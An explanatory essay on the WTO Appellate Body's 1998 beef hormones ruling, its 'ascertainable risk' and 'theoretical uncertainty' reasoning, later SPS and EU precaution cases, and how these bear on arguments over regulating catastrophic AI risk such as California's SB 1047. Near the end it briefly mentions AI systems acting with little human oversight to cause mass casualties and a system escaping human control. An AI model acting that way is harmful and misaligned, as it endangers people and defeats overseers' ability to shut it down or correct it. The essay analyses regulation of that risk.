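# The WTO beef hormones ruling on "ascertainable risk" and the regulation of speculative AI risks

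## The beef hormone dispute and what the 1998 ruling said about risk

The beef hormone dispute is a trade case that the United States and Canada brought to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1996 against a European ban on meat from cattle raised with growth hormones. WTO member states can sue one another for breaking the organization's trade treaties. In January 1998 the Appellate Body, the WTO's standing appeal tribunal, ruled against the ban. Its report, *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), based the decision on Europe's failure to produce a risk assessment that supported the ban.

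To reach their decision, the three members who heard the appeal had to decide what counts as a risk. Science cannot prove that a substance will never do harm, and they held that the doubt this always leaves is not the kind of risk a government has to assess. In the same paragraph, they refused to set a minimum size for the risks that do count. Both statements matter to anyone who wants to regulate a harm that has not happened yet, including the mass death or extinction that some people fear from advanced AI.

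### The ban, the complaints and the treaty

The European Communities, the forerunner of the European Union, began restricting hormones in livestock with a 1981 directive. It forbade farmers to give animals substances with a hormonal action, but let member states permit five of them for fattening while officials studied the effects. A 1988 directive ended that exception. The dispute covered six hormones. Cattle and people produce three of them naturally (oestradiol-17β, progesterone and testosterone), and the other three are synthetic (trenbolone acetate, zeranol and melengestrol acetate, or MGA). European farmers could not fatten cattle with any of the six, and nobody could sell or import meat from animals that had received them for that purpose. Vets could still use some of them as medicine.

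A WTO case starts before a panel, a tribunal set up for that case, which hears the evidence and makes the first ruling. The full membership then endorses or rejects that ruling (WTO, *A unique contribution*). Either side may appeal, but only on points of law, and three of the Appellate Body's seven members hear each appeal, according to the WTO. In the hormones case, the same three panellists heard both complaints. They questioned scientific experts over two days in February 1997 and ruled against Europe that August. Their report on the American complaint is the WTO's *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1997).

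In its 1998 ruling, the Appellate Body took most of the Panel's facts as given, without doing its own toxicology, and asked whether the Panel had read the treaty correctly. Many of its sentences about risk are therefore corrections of the Panel's wording, which affects how one should read them.

The treaty was the Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement), which came into force with the WTO on 1 January 1995. It applies to measures that protect human, animal or plant life or health from risks such as food contaminants, pests and diseases. The WTO Secretariat described the problem behind the treaty in a guide reprinted in *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025). Governments need to keep unsafe food out, but they also come under pressure to use health rules as cover for protecting domestic producers, and the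 technical complexity of such rules makes the abuse hard to challenge. The negotiators chose science as the test for these rules. Each member may choose its own level of protection, even one higher than international standards provide, but must show the evidence for its measures.

Two provisions set out that duty. Article 2.2 allows a member to apply a health measure only to the extent needed to protect life or health. The member must base the measure on scientific principles and may not maintain it "without sufficient scientific evidence", except as Article 5.7 allows for temporary measures. Article 5.1 requires the member to base the measure on an assessment of the risks, "as appropriate to the circumstances". For food, an annex defines risk assessment as "the evaluation of the potential for adverse effects on human or animal health" from additives, contaminants, toxins or disease-causing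 organisms. Europe also invoked the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible harm. The Appellate Body held that the principle does not override Article 5.1.

### What counts as a risk

The argument over risk began with the word "potential" in the annex. The Panel had read it as "potential or probability", and the WTO's Appellate Body objected (paragraph 184). Citing the *New Shorter Oxford English Dictionary*, the Appellate Body said that "potential" relates to possibility, while "probability" implies some threshold of likelihood. By treating the two as interchangeable, the Panel had introduced "a quantitative dimension to the notion of risk". A government therefore has to evaluate whether harm is possible but need not show that it is likely.

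A bare possibility cannot be enough, though, because almost nothing is strictly impossible. The Appellate Body addressed this indirectly in paragraph 186. The Panel had repeatedly referred to an "identifiable risk", and in a footnote to a "scientifically identified risk", without defining either term. The Appellate Body admitted that it was unsure what the Panel meant. It charitably suggested that the Panel might just have meant an *ascertainable* risk, because if nobody can ascertain a risk, "how does a Member ever know or demonstrate that it exists?"

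The word "ascertainable" does not appear in Article 2.2, Article 5.1 or the annex's definition of risk assessment. The Appellate Body never defined it beyond that rhetorical question, and left it out of the formal findings at the end of the report. The natural, modest reading is that an ascertainable risk is one whose existence a government can come to know and show by evidence.

The opposite of an ascertainable risk is easier to define, because it comes from an argument that Europe made. Europe told the WTO Panel that none of the studies proved beyond doubt that hormone residues carry no risk. JECFA, the expert committee on food additives of the UN's food and health agencies, had called the residues only "unlikely" to pose a hazard. Europe treated the remaining doubt as a risk in itself, and since its policy was to accept no risk above zero, it thought a ban followed. The United States answered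 that science can never prove the absence of risk. The Panel agreed, because its experts had told it that no substance can ever be proven completely safe, and Europe itself had conceded that a risk of this kind was not identifiable, which meant that no scientist could assess it.

The Appellate Body accepted this part of the Panel's reasoning and said that such "theoretical uncertainty" is not the kind of risk that Article 5.1 requires governments to assess. It could hardly have held otherwise, because this kind of doubt applies equally to every substance, to cabbage as much as to zeranol. If such doubt were enough, any government could ban any food and cite the limits of science as its assessment, and Article 5.1 would have no effect. But the exclusion applies only where the sole objection to a product is that nobody has proved it safe, so it no longer applies once there is some evidence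 of harm, even if the harm is rare.

The Panel seemed in places to want a risk assessment to establish a minimum magnitude of risk. In the rest of paragraph 186, the Appellate Body said that such a quantitative requirement "finds no basis in the SPS Agreement". Quoting only the sentence on theoretical uncertainty leaves out this half of the holding.

Evidence of risk does not have to come from a laboratory either. The Panel had called risk assessment a scientific process, and the Appellate Body accepted this if it meant systematic, disciplined and objective enquiry (paragraph 187), but not if the Panel meant to exclude whatever the methods of the physical sciences cannot quantify. Article 5.2 tells governments to take account of factors such as production processes and inspection methods, which a biochemist cannot simply measure in a laboratory, and the Appellate Body saw no sign that the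 list was complete. It said the risk to be evaluated includes "risk in human societies as they actually exist".

The hormones case involved the risk of misuse, such as a farmer giving an animal too much of a drug and an inspector missing it. The Panel had excluded such risks as matters of "risk management", to do with economic incentives and enforcement. The Appellate Body noted that this term appears nowhere in the agreement and called the blanket exclusion "a fundamental legal error".

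### How closely the measure must follow the science

The Panel had also required proof that European officials actually took the scientific studies into account when they adopted or maintained the ban. It found no mention of the studies in the preambles of the directives. The WTO's Appellate Body rejected this requirement. It read the treaty's words "based on" as describing an objective relationship between a measure and an assessment, regardless of what legislators had in mind at the time. Governments therefore need not carry out an assessment themselves, and may rely on one by another member or by an international organisation (paragraph 190).

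The measure must be rationally related to the risk assessment. In paragraph 193 the Appellate Body said that the results of the assessment must "sufficiently warrant" the measure, meaning that they must reasonably support it. The Panel had been stricter. It compared the scientific conclusion implicit in the ban with the conclusions of the studies and required them to match. The Appellate Body considered this comparison useful but not decisive on its own.

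The Appellate Body gave its reason in paragraph 194. Scientists disagree, and a risk assessment may set out a minority view alongside the mainstream one. Governments usually follow the mainstream view, but an equally responsible government may act in good faith on a "divergent opinion coming from qualified and respected sources". Doing so does not by itself mean that the measure lacks a rational link to the risk assessment, especially where the risk threatens life and people perceive it as a clear and imminent threat. Beyond that, the Appellate Body said, the answer depends on the individual case, which leaves regulators with little to plan by.

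### Why Europe still lost

Europe had a real chance of winning under this reading of the law, but the evidence it had submitted to the Panel was a problem.

The scientists who had looked specifically at growth hormones in meat, including some who advised the European Commission, thought them safe. In 1982 a scientific group advising the Commission, the Communities' executive, concluded that the three natural hormones would not harm consumers under appropriate conditions of use, and asked for more data on trenbolone and zeranol. The group studied those two until 1985, when, according to the WTO Panel, the Commission disbanded it just before it was due to submit its final report. Some of its members published their results privately in *The Veterinary Record*, reporting that trenbolone and zeranol also had no harmful effect under accepted husbandry practices. JECFA came to similar conclusions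 in 1988 and 1989, as did a European scientific conference in 1995.

Europe also had evidence that the hormones might be dangerous. In 1987 the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed oestrogens as carcinogenic, androgens as probably carcinogenic and progestins as possibly carcinogenic. The Appellate Body accepted that this work showed "the existence of a general risk of cancer", but found it not "sufficiently specific to the case at hand" because the agency had not examined residues of these hormones in meat from treated cattle (paragraph 200). Dr Liehr, a scientist on the European delegation, had evidence that oestradiol damages DNA, but only at high doses. He told the expert meeting that low-dose tests were still needed, and suggested that the parties to the dispute might want to pay for them.

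The Panel had almost no evidence on MGA. Europe argued that because MGA mimics progesterone, the cancer agency's work on progestins must be relevant to it. The Appellate Body replied that no study before the Panel showed how closely MGA resembles other progestins or how its residues affect people who eat them. The United States and Canada had declined to submit any assessment of MGA, saying that the material they knew of was confidential. The result looks harsh, since Europe lost on MGA for lack of evidence after its opponents had withheld theirs.

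The risk of misuse might have justified the ban, since nearly all the reassuring studies assumed good veterinary practice. The Appellate Body had insisted that misuse counts, but it found little assessment of that risk. The European Parliament had held an inquiry that led to a report in 1989, but Europe gave the Panel none of the underlying studies. One paper from the 1995 conference offered a theoretical framework for analysing abuse and control problems but did not investigate any actual ones. The Appellate Body wrote that this paper was at best the beginning of an assessment.

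### One cancer in a million

Dr Lucier, a toxicologist with the US Department of Health and Human Services and one of the Panel's expert advisers, did put a number on the harm. According to the transcript annexed to the WTO's 1997 report, he reasoned that the oestrogens circulating naturally in women's bodies already contribute to cancer, so women are already past any safe threshold that may exist. Because the body cannot distinguish an extra molecule of oestradiol from the ones it makes, he argued, each extra molecule adds a very small risk.

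Dr Lucier then estimated the size of the added risk. Of every million women in the United States, Canada and Europe, about 110,000 will get breast cancer. Perhaps several thousand of those cases are related to oestrogens from outside the body, in eggs, plants, fungi and meat. One of the 110,000 would come from eating meat with oestrogens added as a growth promoter, even if farmers used them as prescribed. This upper bound assumed that a person ate 500 grams of meat a day over a lifetime. He agreed that the true figure could lie anywhere between zero and one.

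The Panel dismissed the expert's estimate in a footnote, calling it only "a statistical range of 0 to 1 in a million" and not a scientifically identified risk. It also misstated his evidence, attributing the figure to all the oestrogen in treated meat when he had meant the small fraction added for growth. The WTO's Appellate Body corrected this mistake but found that the Panel had not acted in bad faith.

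It also did a sum. In footnote 182 it supposed that the estimate was realistic and applied it to the 1995 population of the European Union:

371,000,000 people × 1/1,000,000 = 371 people

The Appellate Body called it noteworthy that "up to 371 persons" might get cancer. Europe's representative had done a similar multiplication at the expert meeting and got 300 to 350. Dr Ritter, another of the Panel's advisers, had objected that one in a million was the top of a range that might include zero, and that quoting a single number was misleading. The words "up to" in the Appellate Body's footnote partly address his objection.

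Another problem with the sum is that the statement the Appellate Body quoted is about a million *women*, but the footnote applies it to everybody. If about half of the 371 million people were women, the maximum falls from 371 cases to roughly 185. Dr Lucier was partly to blame, because elsewhere in the meeting he spoke of a million "people" while saying that he had breast cancer in mind. The total is also a lifetime figure, so even 371 cases would come to about five a year over 75 years, and only if the whole population ate half a kilo of treated meat every day.

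Dr Lucier's one-in-a-million risk estimate did not decide the case because the Appellate Body objected to its basis. He had not carried out or supervised studies of hormone residues in meat from treated cattle, so his single divergent opinion was not enough to overturn the conclusions of scientists who had studied those residues (paragraph 198). The Appellate Body did not dismiss the risk as too small, and after paragraph 186 it could hardly have done so.

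This fits a little awkwardly with the Appellate Body's openness to minority views four paragraphs earlier. Dr Lucier was plainly qualified, with over 20 years of research into how hormones act on cells. But the two passages can be reconciled, because paragraph 194 refers to qualified scientists "who have investigated the particular issue at hand". Even a careful extrapolation from known mechanisms did not meet that description, and specific studies pointed the other way. The Appellate Body did not have to decide whether the extrapolation would have sufficed without those studies against it, although its treatment of the MGA analogy suggests that it might not have.

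### What became of the ban

The Panel had found three breaches of the agreement. The Appellate Body upheld the one under Article 5.1 and reversed the other two. In particular, it rejected the Panel's suggestion that the ban was meant to protect European beef producers, who could not use the hormones either. The European Commission welcomed the outcome in a statement the same day. On 13 February 1998 the WTO's members adopted the Panel's report as the Appellate Body had modified it, according to the WTO's *Dispute Settlement Reports 1998*.

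Europe kept the ban after the ruling and missed its deadline of 13 May 1999 for complying. Arbitrators put the annual harm to American exports at $116.8 million, and that July the United States began charging duties of 100 per cent on European goods of the same value, according to the US trade representative's summary, *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)*. Canada also won the right to retaliate, for 11.3 million Canadian dollars, according to the European Commission's *WT/DS48*. In 2003 Europe amended the ban and declared that it now complied, which led to more litigation and a second Appellate Body report in 2008. A settlement in 2009 gave duty-free access to more beef raised without the hormones. The European Union was still refusing beef raised with them in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute*, published that year.

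## Precaution in the ruling and in later cases

Independently of its studies, Europe also argued to the Appellate Body that the precautionary principle had become customary international law or, failing that, a general principle of law. Customary rules are ones that states follow because they accept them as binding, and they apply without a treaty. Europe wanted the WTO to read Articles 5.1 and 5.2 in light of this principle, so that a government could act on a risk even if scientists around the world did not all agree that it was possible or on its size.

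The United States replied that precaution was an "approach" and not a principle. Canada said that it was not yet law but conceded that it was emerging and might become law. The WTO's Appellate Body thought it "less than clear" that states had widely accepted the principle, and "unnecessary, and probably imprudent" to take a position on such an abstract question (paragraph 123). In its footnotes, it cited scholars on both sides and noted that the International Court of Justice, in a dispute over dams on the Danube decided four months earlier, had acknowledged new environmental norms without naming precaution as one of them.

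Other tribunals have been about as careful. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, but did not say that it already was.

### What the Appellate Body did decide about precaution

Whatever the status of precaution elsewhere, the Appellate Body noted in paragraph 124 of its ruling that the SPS Agreement's negotiators did not make the principle a ground for justifying measures that break the agreement's other rules. Unless the text clearly says otherwise, a panel must interpret those rules in the ordinary way. Precaution therefore could not override Articles 5.1 and 5.2, and Europe still needed a risk assessment.

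The Panel thought the negotiators had put precaution into Article 5.7, which allows temporary measures. The Appellate Body agreed but also found precaution in the sixth paragraph of the preamble and in Article 3.3, which recognise that a member may choose a higher level of protection than international standards imply.

The Appellate Body then added that a panel deciding whether a government has enough scientific evidence should remember that responsible governments usually act with "prudence and precaution" where there is a risk of irreversible harm, such as death. This most naturally means that less evidence may be enough when the harm is grave and permanent. The Appellate Body did not say how much less, but it still required some evidence, and it ruled against the hormone ban.

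These paragraphs concern what a government *may* do, and none of them obliges it to act, so they do not support the claim that precaution requires states to regulate AI.

### Temporary measures under Article 5.7

Europe could have tried to defend the hormone ban as a temporary measure under Article 5.7, but it expressly told the Panel that it was not relying on that provision. The first detailed account of Article 5.7 came a year later, in a case the United States brought against Japan. To keep out codling moth, a fruit pest, Japan required exporters to prove that their quarantine treatment worked on each variety of a fruit, even if it had already worked on other varieties.

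The Appellate Body's report in *Japan* (1999) set out four conditions, all of which a government must meet for Article 5.7 to protect a provisional measure. The government may adopt the measure only if the relevant scientific evidence is insufficient, and must base it on the pertinent information available. To keep the measure, it must seek the additional information needed for a more objective assessment of the risk and review the measure within a reasonable period.

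Japan failed on the duties to investigate and review. The information it had collected did not address whether differences between varieties affected the treatment. The reasonable period for review depends on the case, including how hard the missing information is to get, and Japan could have got it fairly easily.

The condition that evidence be insufficient caused more trouble. In *Japan–Apples* (2003), Japan defended its restrictions on American apples, which it feared would bring in fire blight, a bacterial disease of fruit trees. Scientists had long studied fire blight, but Japan said some questions about its transmission remained open. It called this "unresolved uncertainty" and argued that Article 5.7 should cover it, along with the "new uncertainty" that arises from a newly identified risk.

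The Appellate Body disagreed, in a passage that Weiler and colleagues reprint. It held that evidence is insufficient if it does not allow an adequate risk assessment "in quantitative or qualitative terms", and that insufficient evidence and scientific uncertainty are "not interchangeable". An assessor with hundreds of studies may still be unsure of the answer, but can describe the risk and say how unsure they are. A government in that position has to rely on a risk assessment under Article 5.1.

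In principle this leaves no gap, because a government can base a lasting measure on an adequate risk assessment if one is possible and act provisionally if not. Neither option justifies a measure when an assessment is possible but the government has done it badly or the results do not support the measure. Japan's 1999 analysis was inadequate because it did not examine the risk from apple fruit in particular, although the danger of fire blight varies a lot between host plants, and did not evaluate the risk under the different measures that Japan might have applied.

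A provisional measure under Article 5.7 must also rest on more than theoretical uncertainty. It requires "available pertinent information", and the fact that nobody can prove a product safe hardly counts as information about that product.

### How later rulings changed the 1998 test

The first case to apply the test was *Australia–Salmon*, which the Appellate Body decided in October 1998. Australia banned imports of uncooked Canadian salmon to keep out fish diseases. In December 1996, its government had finished a report on the risk, which recommended keeping the ban.

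In the hormones case, the Appellate Body had offered "ascertainable" as a guess at what the Panel meant. In the salmon case, it stated flatly that the risk in a risk assessment must be ascertainable, but added that a government may still choose "zero risk" as its level of protection. These statements are compatible because Australia could refuse to accept any chance of a fish disease getting in, but first had to show that the disease might arrive with the salmon.

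The ruling also made the test stricter for pests and diseases. The treaty's annex uses the word "likelihood" for their entry or spread, but "potential" for harm from food, so for pests and diseases a government has to evaluate how probable the harm is, not just show that it is possible. It may do this in words instead of numbers, and there is still no minimum probability. Australia's report contained only some evaluation of likelihood, which was not enough. Australia also admitted bait herring and live ornamental fish, which posed at least as great a disease risk as the salmon. The Appellate Body concluded that the salmon ban was a disguised restriction on trade.

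In *EC–Asbestos* (2001), by contrast, the Appellate Body upheld a French ban on asbestos that Canada, an exporter, had challenged. The case fell outside the SPS Agreement because the danger did not come from food, pests or disease. The Appellate Body instead decided it under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on trade in goods, which has an exception for measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". It said that France did not have to quantify the risk, and that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. It thus applied the parts of the hormones ruling most favourable to regulators under GATT as well. The case did not test speculative risk, though, because asbestos was already a known carcinogen.

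Of these cases, *EC–Biotech* (2006) comes closest to a dispute about a new technology. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained that Europe had stopped approving genetically modified crops between 1999 and 2003, and that six European countries had banned some products that European authorities had already approved. A panel decided the case, and neither side appealed.

The Panel decided much of the case on procedural grounds and did not rule on whether genetically modified food is safe. It found that the general halt had caused "undue delay" in Europe's approval process, but it did not treat the halt as a health measure that needed its own risk assessment. The national bans did need one. Europe's scientific committees had already assessed the products and reached favourable conclusions, so the evidence was sufficient for an assessment, and the six countries could not use Article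 5.7. The Panel did accept that a government may consider how confident the scientists are in their assessment when it chooses a measure. Like the Appellate Body before it, the Panel declined to decide the status of the precautionary principle.

This gives governments an incentive not to commission early safety reviews of new products. If a review is reassuring, the government may lose the option of a provisional ban. Without a review, it keeps that option for longer, at least until somebody asks what it has done to obtain more information.

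By 2008 Europe had a permanent ban on meat treated with oestradiol and provisional bans for the other five hormones. A panel had found fault with both, but the Appellate Body reversed those findings in its second hormones report, the WTO's *United States* (2008). It told panels not to decide for themselves which scientists were right. A panel should check that the science comes from a qualified and respected source, that the assessor's reasoning is objective and coherent, and that the results sufficiently warrant the measure.

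The Appellate Body also made Article 5.7 easier to use when scientific knowledge changes. The Panel had required a "critical mass" of new evidence before accepting that once-sufficient evidence had become insufficient. The Appellate Body thought this too inflexible, because governments should not have to wait for a scientific revolution. It also accepted that a government seeking more protection than international standards provide may have to ask questions that those standards did not need to answer. But scientific controversy alone still did not make the evidence insufficient.

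Europe did not quite win, because the Appellate Body did not decide whether the new bans were lawful. It found that the Panel had compromised its consultations by using two experts who had worked on the international assessments Europe was disputing, and it lacked the findings it needed to decide the question itself. The parties settled in 2009, before anyone had resolved it.

*Australia–Apples* (2010) limited the deference a government could expect. New Zealand challenged the conditions Australia had placed on imports of New Zealand apples to keep out a fungal canker, fire blight and a small insect called the apple leafcurling midge. Australia's experts had estimated the probability of each step by which a pest might arrive and spread. Australia argued that where the science was uncertain, a panel should accept such judgements if they fell within the range that respectable scientists would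 consider legitimate.

The Appellate Body refused, and in the paragraph that Weiler and colleagues reprint, it distinguished the science an assessor relies on from the reasoning based on it. The science only has to be legitimate by the standards of the relevant scientific community, but the assessor's conclusions must have "sufficient support" in that science. Experts may therefore use their judgement where data are limited, but they have to explain how they got from the evidence to their numbers, which Australia's experts had not adequately done.

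The argument had changed considerably since 1998. By this point, governments were mostly losing because their risk assessments were incomplete or poorly reasoned, and much less often because the risk itself was imaginary.

### The EU courts on hypothetical risk

The EU's own courts made a similar distinction in *Pfizer* (2002). The EU had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic Pfizer sold as a growth promoter for livestock, because officials feared that resistant bacteria would pass from animals to people. Pfizer sued, and the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) held that a preventive measure cannot rest on a "purely hypothetical approach" to risk, meaning scientifically unverified conjecture.

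Pfizer still lost. The court said the risk need not be fully proven, as long as the data available at the time adequately supported it. The EU's scientific advisers had not thought the drug posed an immediate risk, but the court allowed the EU institutions to depart from that advice because the institutions had given scientific reasons of comparable weight.

People who quote the phrase about hypothetical risk tend to leave out this result. The court and the Appellate Body both excluded roughly the same thing, worry with no evidence behind it, and both accepted evidence well short of proof. The main difference is the status of precaution. The EU's founding treaty made it a basis of environmental policy, and the court treated it as a principle that allows authorities to act while the science is uncertain. At the WTO, a government has to justify its caution under a specific provision. EU judges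 also gave the EU institutions wide discretion over complex scientific questions, while WTO panels in the early cases were less willing to give governments such discretion.

### Does the test suit new technologies?

One objection is that the hormones ruling rewarded evidence specific to the product in dispute, and a new technology has little of it. The best information may belong to the producer, as with MGA, or may not exist until people have used the product for years. Article 5.7 is supposed to cover this situation, but it depends on a government being able to learn more through further research within a reasonable period, which is not possible for some questions about long-term or rare effects.

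Lang (2008), in *Provisional measures under Article 5.7*, considered a related problem in which a government rightly adopts a provisional measure but then refuses to do the further research. Since all four conditions must be met, the government would seem to lose its defence even though the evidence is still as thin and the danger remains. Lang worried that rulings like these could make it hard for governments to design food safety rules that are both effective and lawful.

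Sungjoon Cho, in an article that Weiler and colleagues excerpt, objected to judging science in court at all. He argued that Europe and America understood the science of hormones differently because of their histories, and that the losing side will see a tribunal that imposes one view on it as illegitimate. He preferred continuing dialogue between regulators. The beef dispute gives him some support, since a negotiated deal calmed it when the rulings had not. But the deal did not require the two sides to agree about oestradiol, and dialogue keeps the exporter shut out of the market while it lasts.

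The standard reply is that without such a test, any government could protect its farmers and call it caution. In the guide that Weiler and colleagues reprint, the WTO Secretariat expected pressure to use health rules this way to grow as other trade barriers fell. *Australia–Salmon* shows that the worry had some basis. Australia restricted salmon imports on the grounds of fish disease but let in frozen bait, which a government very worried about disease would not normally do.

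The reply is weaker for sincere measures. In the hormones case the Appellate Body rejected the claim that Europe's motive was protectionist but still ruled against it, because Article 5.1 applies whatever the motive. The test therefore rules out some sincere precautions as well as disguised protectionism. That may be acceptable for beef and apples, where a mistaken refusal to regulate usually does limited damage and a government can correct the mistake later. It is harder to defend where the harm would be irreversible, which is presumably why the Appellate Body included its remark about prudence.

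### The position in 2026

The Appellate Body, which developed this case law, no longer functions, and all seven of its seats are empty (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). The EU says that access to binding, two-stage dispute settlement has not been guaranteed since 11 December 2019 (EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, 2026, *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026*).

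On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members that the WTO start filling the vacancies on its Appellate Body. It was the group's 102nd such proposal, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), and the United States again refused to support it. The United States complains that the Appellate Body invented rights and obligations that members had never agreed to.

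Panels still hear cases, but a losing government can block a ruling's adoption by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members. Kanth reported that the United States did this in February 2026, after a panel ruled on its clean-energy tax credits. Some WTO members have agreed to send appeals to arbitrators instead, but the agreement binds only those who have joined. Panels can still follow the old rulings on risk, but there is no working Appellate Body to revise them.

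WTO rulings also have some influence outside the organization. In March 2024 the British and Scottish governments closed their North Sea waters to fishing for sandeels, small fish that seabirds eat. The EU challenged the closure under its post-Brexit trade agreement with the United Kingdom, which requires each side to base such measures on the "best available scientific advice". The agreement also tells tribunals to take relevant WTO interpretations into account.

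In the arbitration decided in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Ruling* (2025), both sides cited WTO health cases. The EU, often the defendant in such disputes, used the 2008 hormones report to argue that the British modelling lacked scientific rigour. The United Kingdom used the 1998 report to argue that a measure can be based on advice without conforming to it, and warned against importing WTO concepts wholesale into a fisheries treaty.

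The arbitrators accepted that they could consider WTO law, but they used it sparingly. They asked whether there was a "rational or objective relationship" between the closure and the advice, a phrase from the SPS cases. Both parties had agreed on that test, and the arbitrators did not cite an SPS ruling for it. They saw no need to decide whether a WTO rule on the burden of proof applied.

The Permanent Court of Arbitration tribunal was applying a text that is more permissive on precaution. The fisheries chapter provides that a lack of adequate scientific information does not justify postponing conservation measures. The arbitrators said this approach can apply where the science is either uncertain or insufficient, whereas in *Japan–Apples* the Appellate Body had allowed provisional measures only where the evidence was insufficient. They left open whether precaution could justify a measure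 based on deficient scientific advice.

According to the UK government's *Government response*, the tribunal found that both closures were based on the best available science. It upheld the Scottish closure in full but ruled against the English one because the government had not properly considered whether it was proportionate, a question about the costs to fishermen rather than the evidence of risk.

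## The argument over speculative AI risks, 2019 to 2026

Writing about AI seldom mentions the hormones ruling, and only one work seems to make much use of it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites paragraphs 123, 124 and 194 of the ruling in arguing that international law permits and even requires states to regulate AI, because it might cause human extinction.

No opponent of AI regulation appears to have quoted paragraph 186 or its phrase "theoretical uncertainty". This is slightly surprising, since the passage would suit them well. Several of them reason in much the same way without it, so reading their arguments alongside the ruling should show how much it would help them.

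### The critics and California's SB 1047

In February 2019 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, published *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, by Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin. Castro and McLaughlin argued that a focus on "speculative concerns" would limit the development and adoption of AI. They wanted governments instead to follow an "innovation principle", the assumption that most innovations are beneficial and carry little risk, and to fix specific problems if they occur.

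The law professor John McGinnis applied similar reasoning to the risk of extinction in *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022). Druzin and colleagues quote him as saying there is "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risks at present.

In 2024 the dispute reached the California legislature with a bill known as SB 1047. Under the bill, developers of the most advanced models would have needed a way to shut a model down completely before they could start training it. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent it. Critical harm included mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, caused by a model that acted with little human oversight and did things that would be crimes if a person did them.

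The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, said the bill would force developers to write "speculative fiction" about "nightmare scenarios for which there is no basis in reality". The California Chamber of Commerce said it would make AI business too risky in the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting in his veto message that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He wanted rules with a firmer empirical basis but agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, so the veto gives little support to the Chamber of Progress's view that the risk is imaginary.

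In January 2025 the Trump administration revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety and promised in a new order to remove policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation".

None of these critics appears to have relied on WTO law. Their case can be reconstructed, with paragraph 186 added, as an argument from four premises to the conclusion that no law should address catastrophic AI risk yet.

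1. A government should not restrict a technology because of a risk that it cannot ascertain.

The ruling that a critic would cite here only interpreted Article 5.1, which governs health measures that affect trade. In paragraph 177 of its report, the Appellate Body described the duty to assess risks as part of a "delicate and carefully negotiated balance" between promoting trade and protecting health. A legislature regulating its own AI companies has not negotiated such a balance with anyone. The Appellate Body was also reluctant to read heavier duties into the treaty than states had plainly accepted (paragraph 165), so it would be odd to treat one of its sentences as a limit on lawmaking in general.

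The usual reason for the WTO test, exposing protectionism, also doesn't apply very well to AI regulation. SB 1047 would have fallen heavily on companies in California, so it would have been a poor way to protect local industry. Some critics, however, do see protectionism in AI regulation, including Nigel Cory and Patrick Grady of the Centre for Data Innovation, who called the EU's approach to AI standards protectionist in 2023.

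The premise has some appeal even without the ruling. In *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!*, Grozdanovski and De Cooman (2023) made a related complaint about the EU's AI Act, drawing on the EU courts' case law. They found that the European Commission (EC) disregarded evidence from its own consultations on several points when it drafted the act, including whether to regulate AI as a whole or sector by sector. They concluded that the relevant risks "were those the EC said they were".

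Grozdanovski and De Cooman accepted that policymakers may act before the science is settled, but wanted policy to have at least a minimal basis in fact. They were writing mainly about harms to people's rights, such as those from biased algorithms, where investigators can collect actual examples. Their complaint applies only partly to human extinction, because there are no past cases to examine.

2. Catastrophic AI risk is a risk of this kind, because it is mere speculation.

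An official analysis of SB 1047 gave critics an argument by describing the bill as a response to possible harm from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". But people can know something about a machine before anyone builds it. Kolt (2024) compares AI developers unfavourably with civil engineers, who treat safety as an inherent part of building a bridge. An engineer can have good reason to worry about a bridge that hasn't been built. The comparison is imperfect because engineers have a much better theory of bridges than anyone has of advanced AI.

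McGinnis relied on the lack of consensus that AI poses an existential risk. Under the ruling, that would not be enough, because a government may follow a respected minority of scientists. A critic who cited paragraph 186 because extinction is unlikely would have an even weaker argument, since the Appellate Body refused in that paragraph to set any minimum probability.

The Chamber of Progress claimed instead that the feared scenarios have no basis at all. If that were true, the risk would be a matter of theoretical uncertainty. But in the hormones case, there were reassuring studies of every hormone except MGA, and the Panel was willing to treat several of those studies as risk assessments (paragraph 196). The critics of SB 1047 had no comparable studies clearing the models the bill covered. They could fairly reply that Europe also lost on MGA, where there was hardly any evidence either way.

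3. Restricting AI would give up benefits that are certain.

Castro and McLaughlin wrote that precaution would undermine economic growth, competitive advantage and social progress, among other things, and McGinnis contrasted "the certainty of substantial benefits" with the disputed risk. The hormones ruling does not support this premise, because Article 5.1 does not require a government to weigh a measure's disadvantages.

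Calling the benefits "certain" is also an overstatement. AI systems already in use have measurable benefits, but SB 1047 was partly about systems nobody had built. If calling those systems dangerous is speculation, so is calling them beneficial. The bill would have required tests and a means of shutdown, so the relevant loss was whatever those precautions would have slowed down or prevented, not the whole value of AI.

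4. Governments can wait until they know more.

McGinnis wanted to postpone any regulation of the existential threat until regulators had "greater knowledge". Others prefer to regulate particular uses as problems appear. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, favours this approach for language models. It argues that precautionary risk management suits older "big data" systems but not language models.

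Waiting makes sense if the first failures are small and correctable. It also reduces the risk of writing rules for the wrong systems, which was part of Newsom's objection. But Druzin and colleagues argue that people may get only one chance with a system that escapes their control. They quote Vanuatu's ambassador, who in 1991 answered calls for conclusive proof of climate change with "The proof, we fear, will kill us." The Appellate Body's remark in paragraph 124 about prudence and irreversible harm also counts against waiting.

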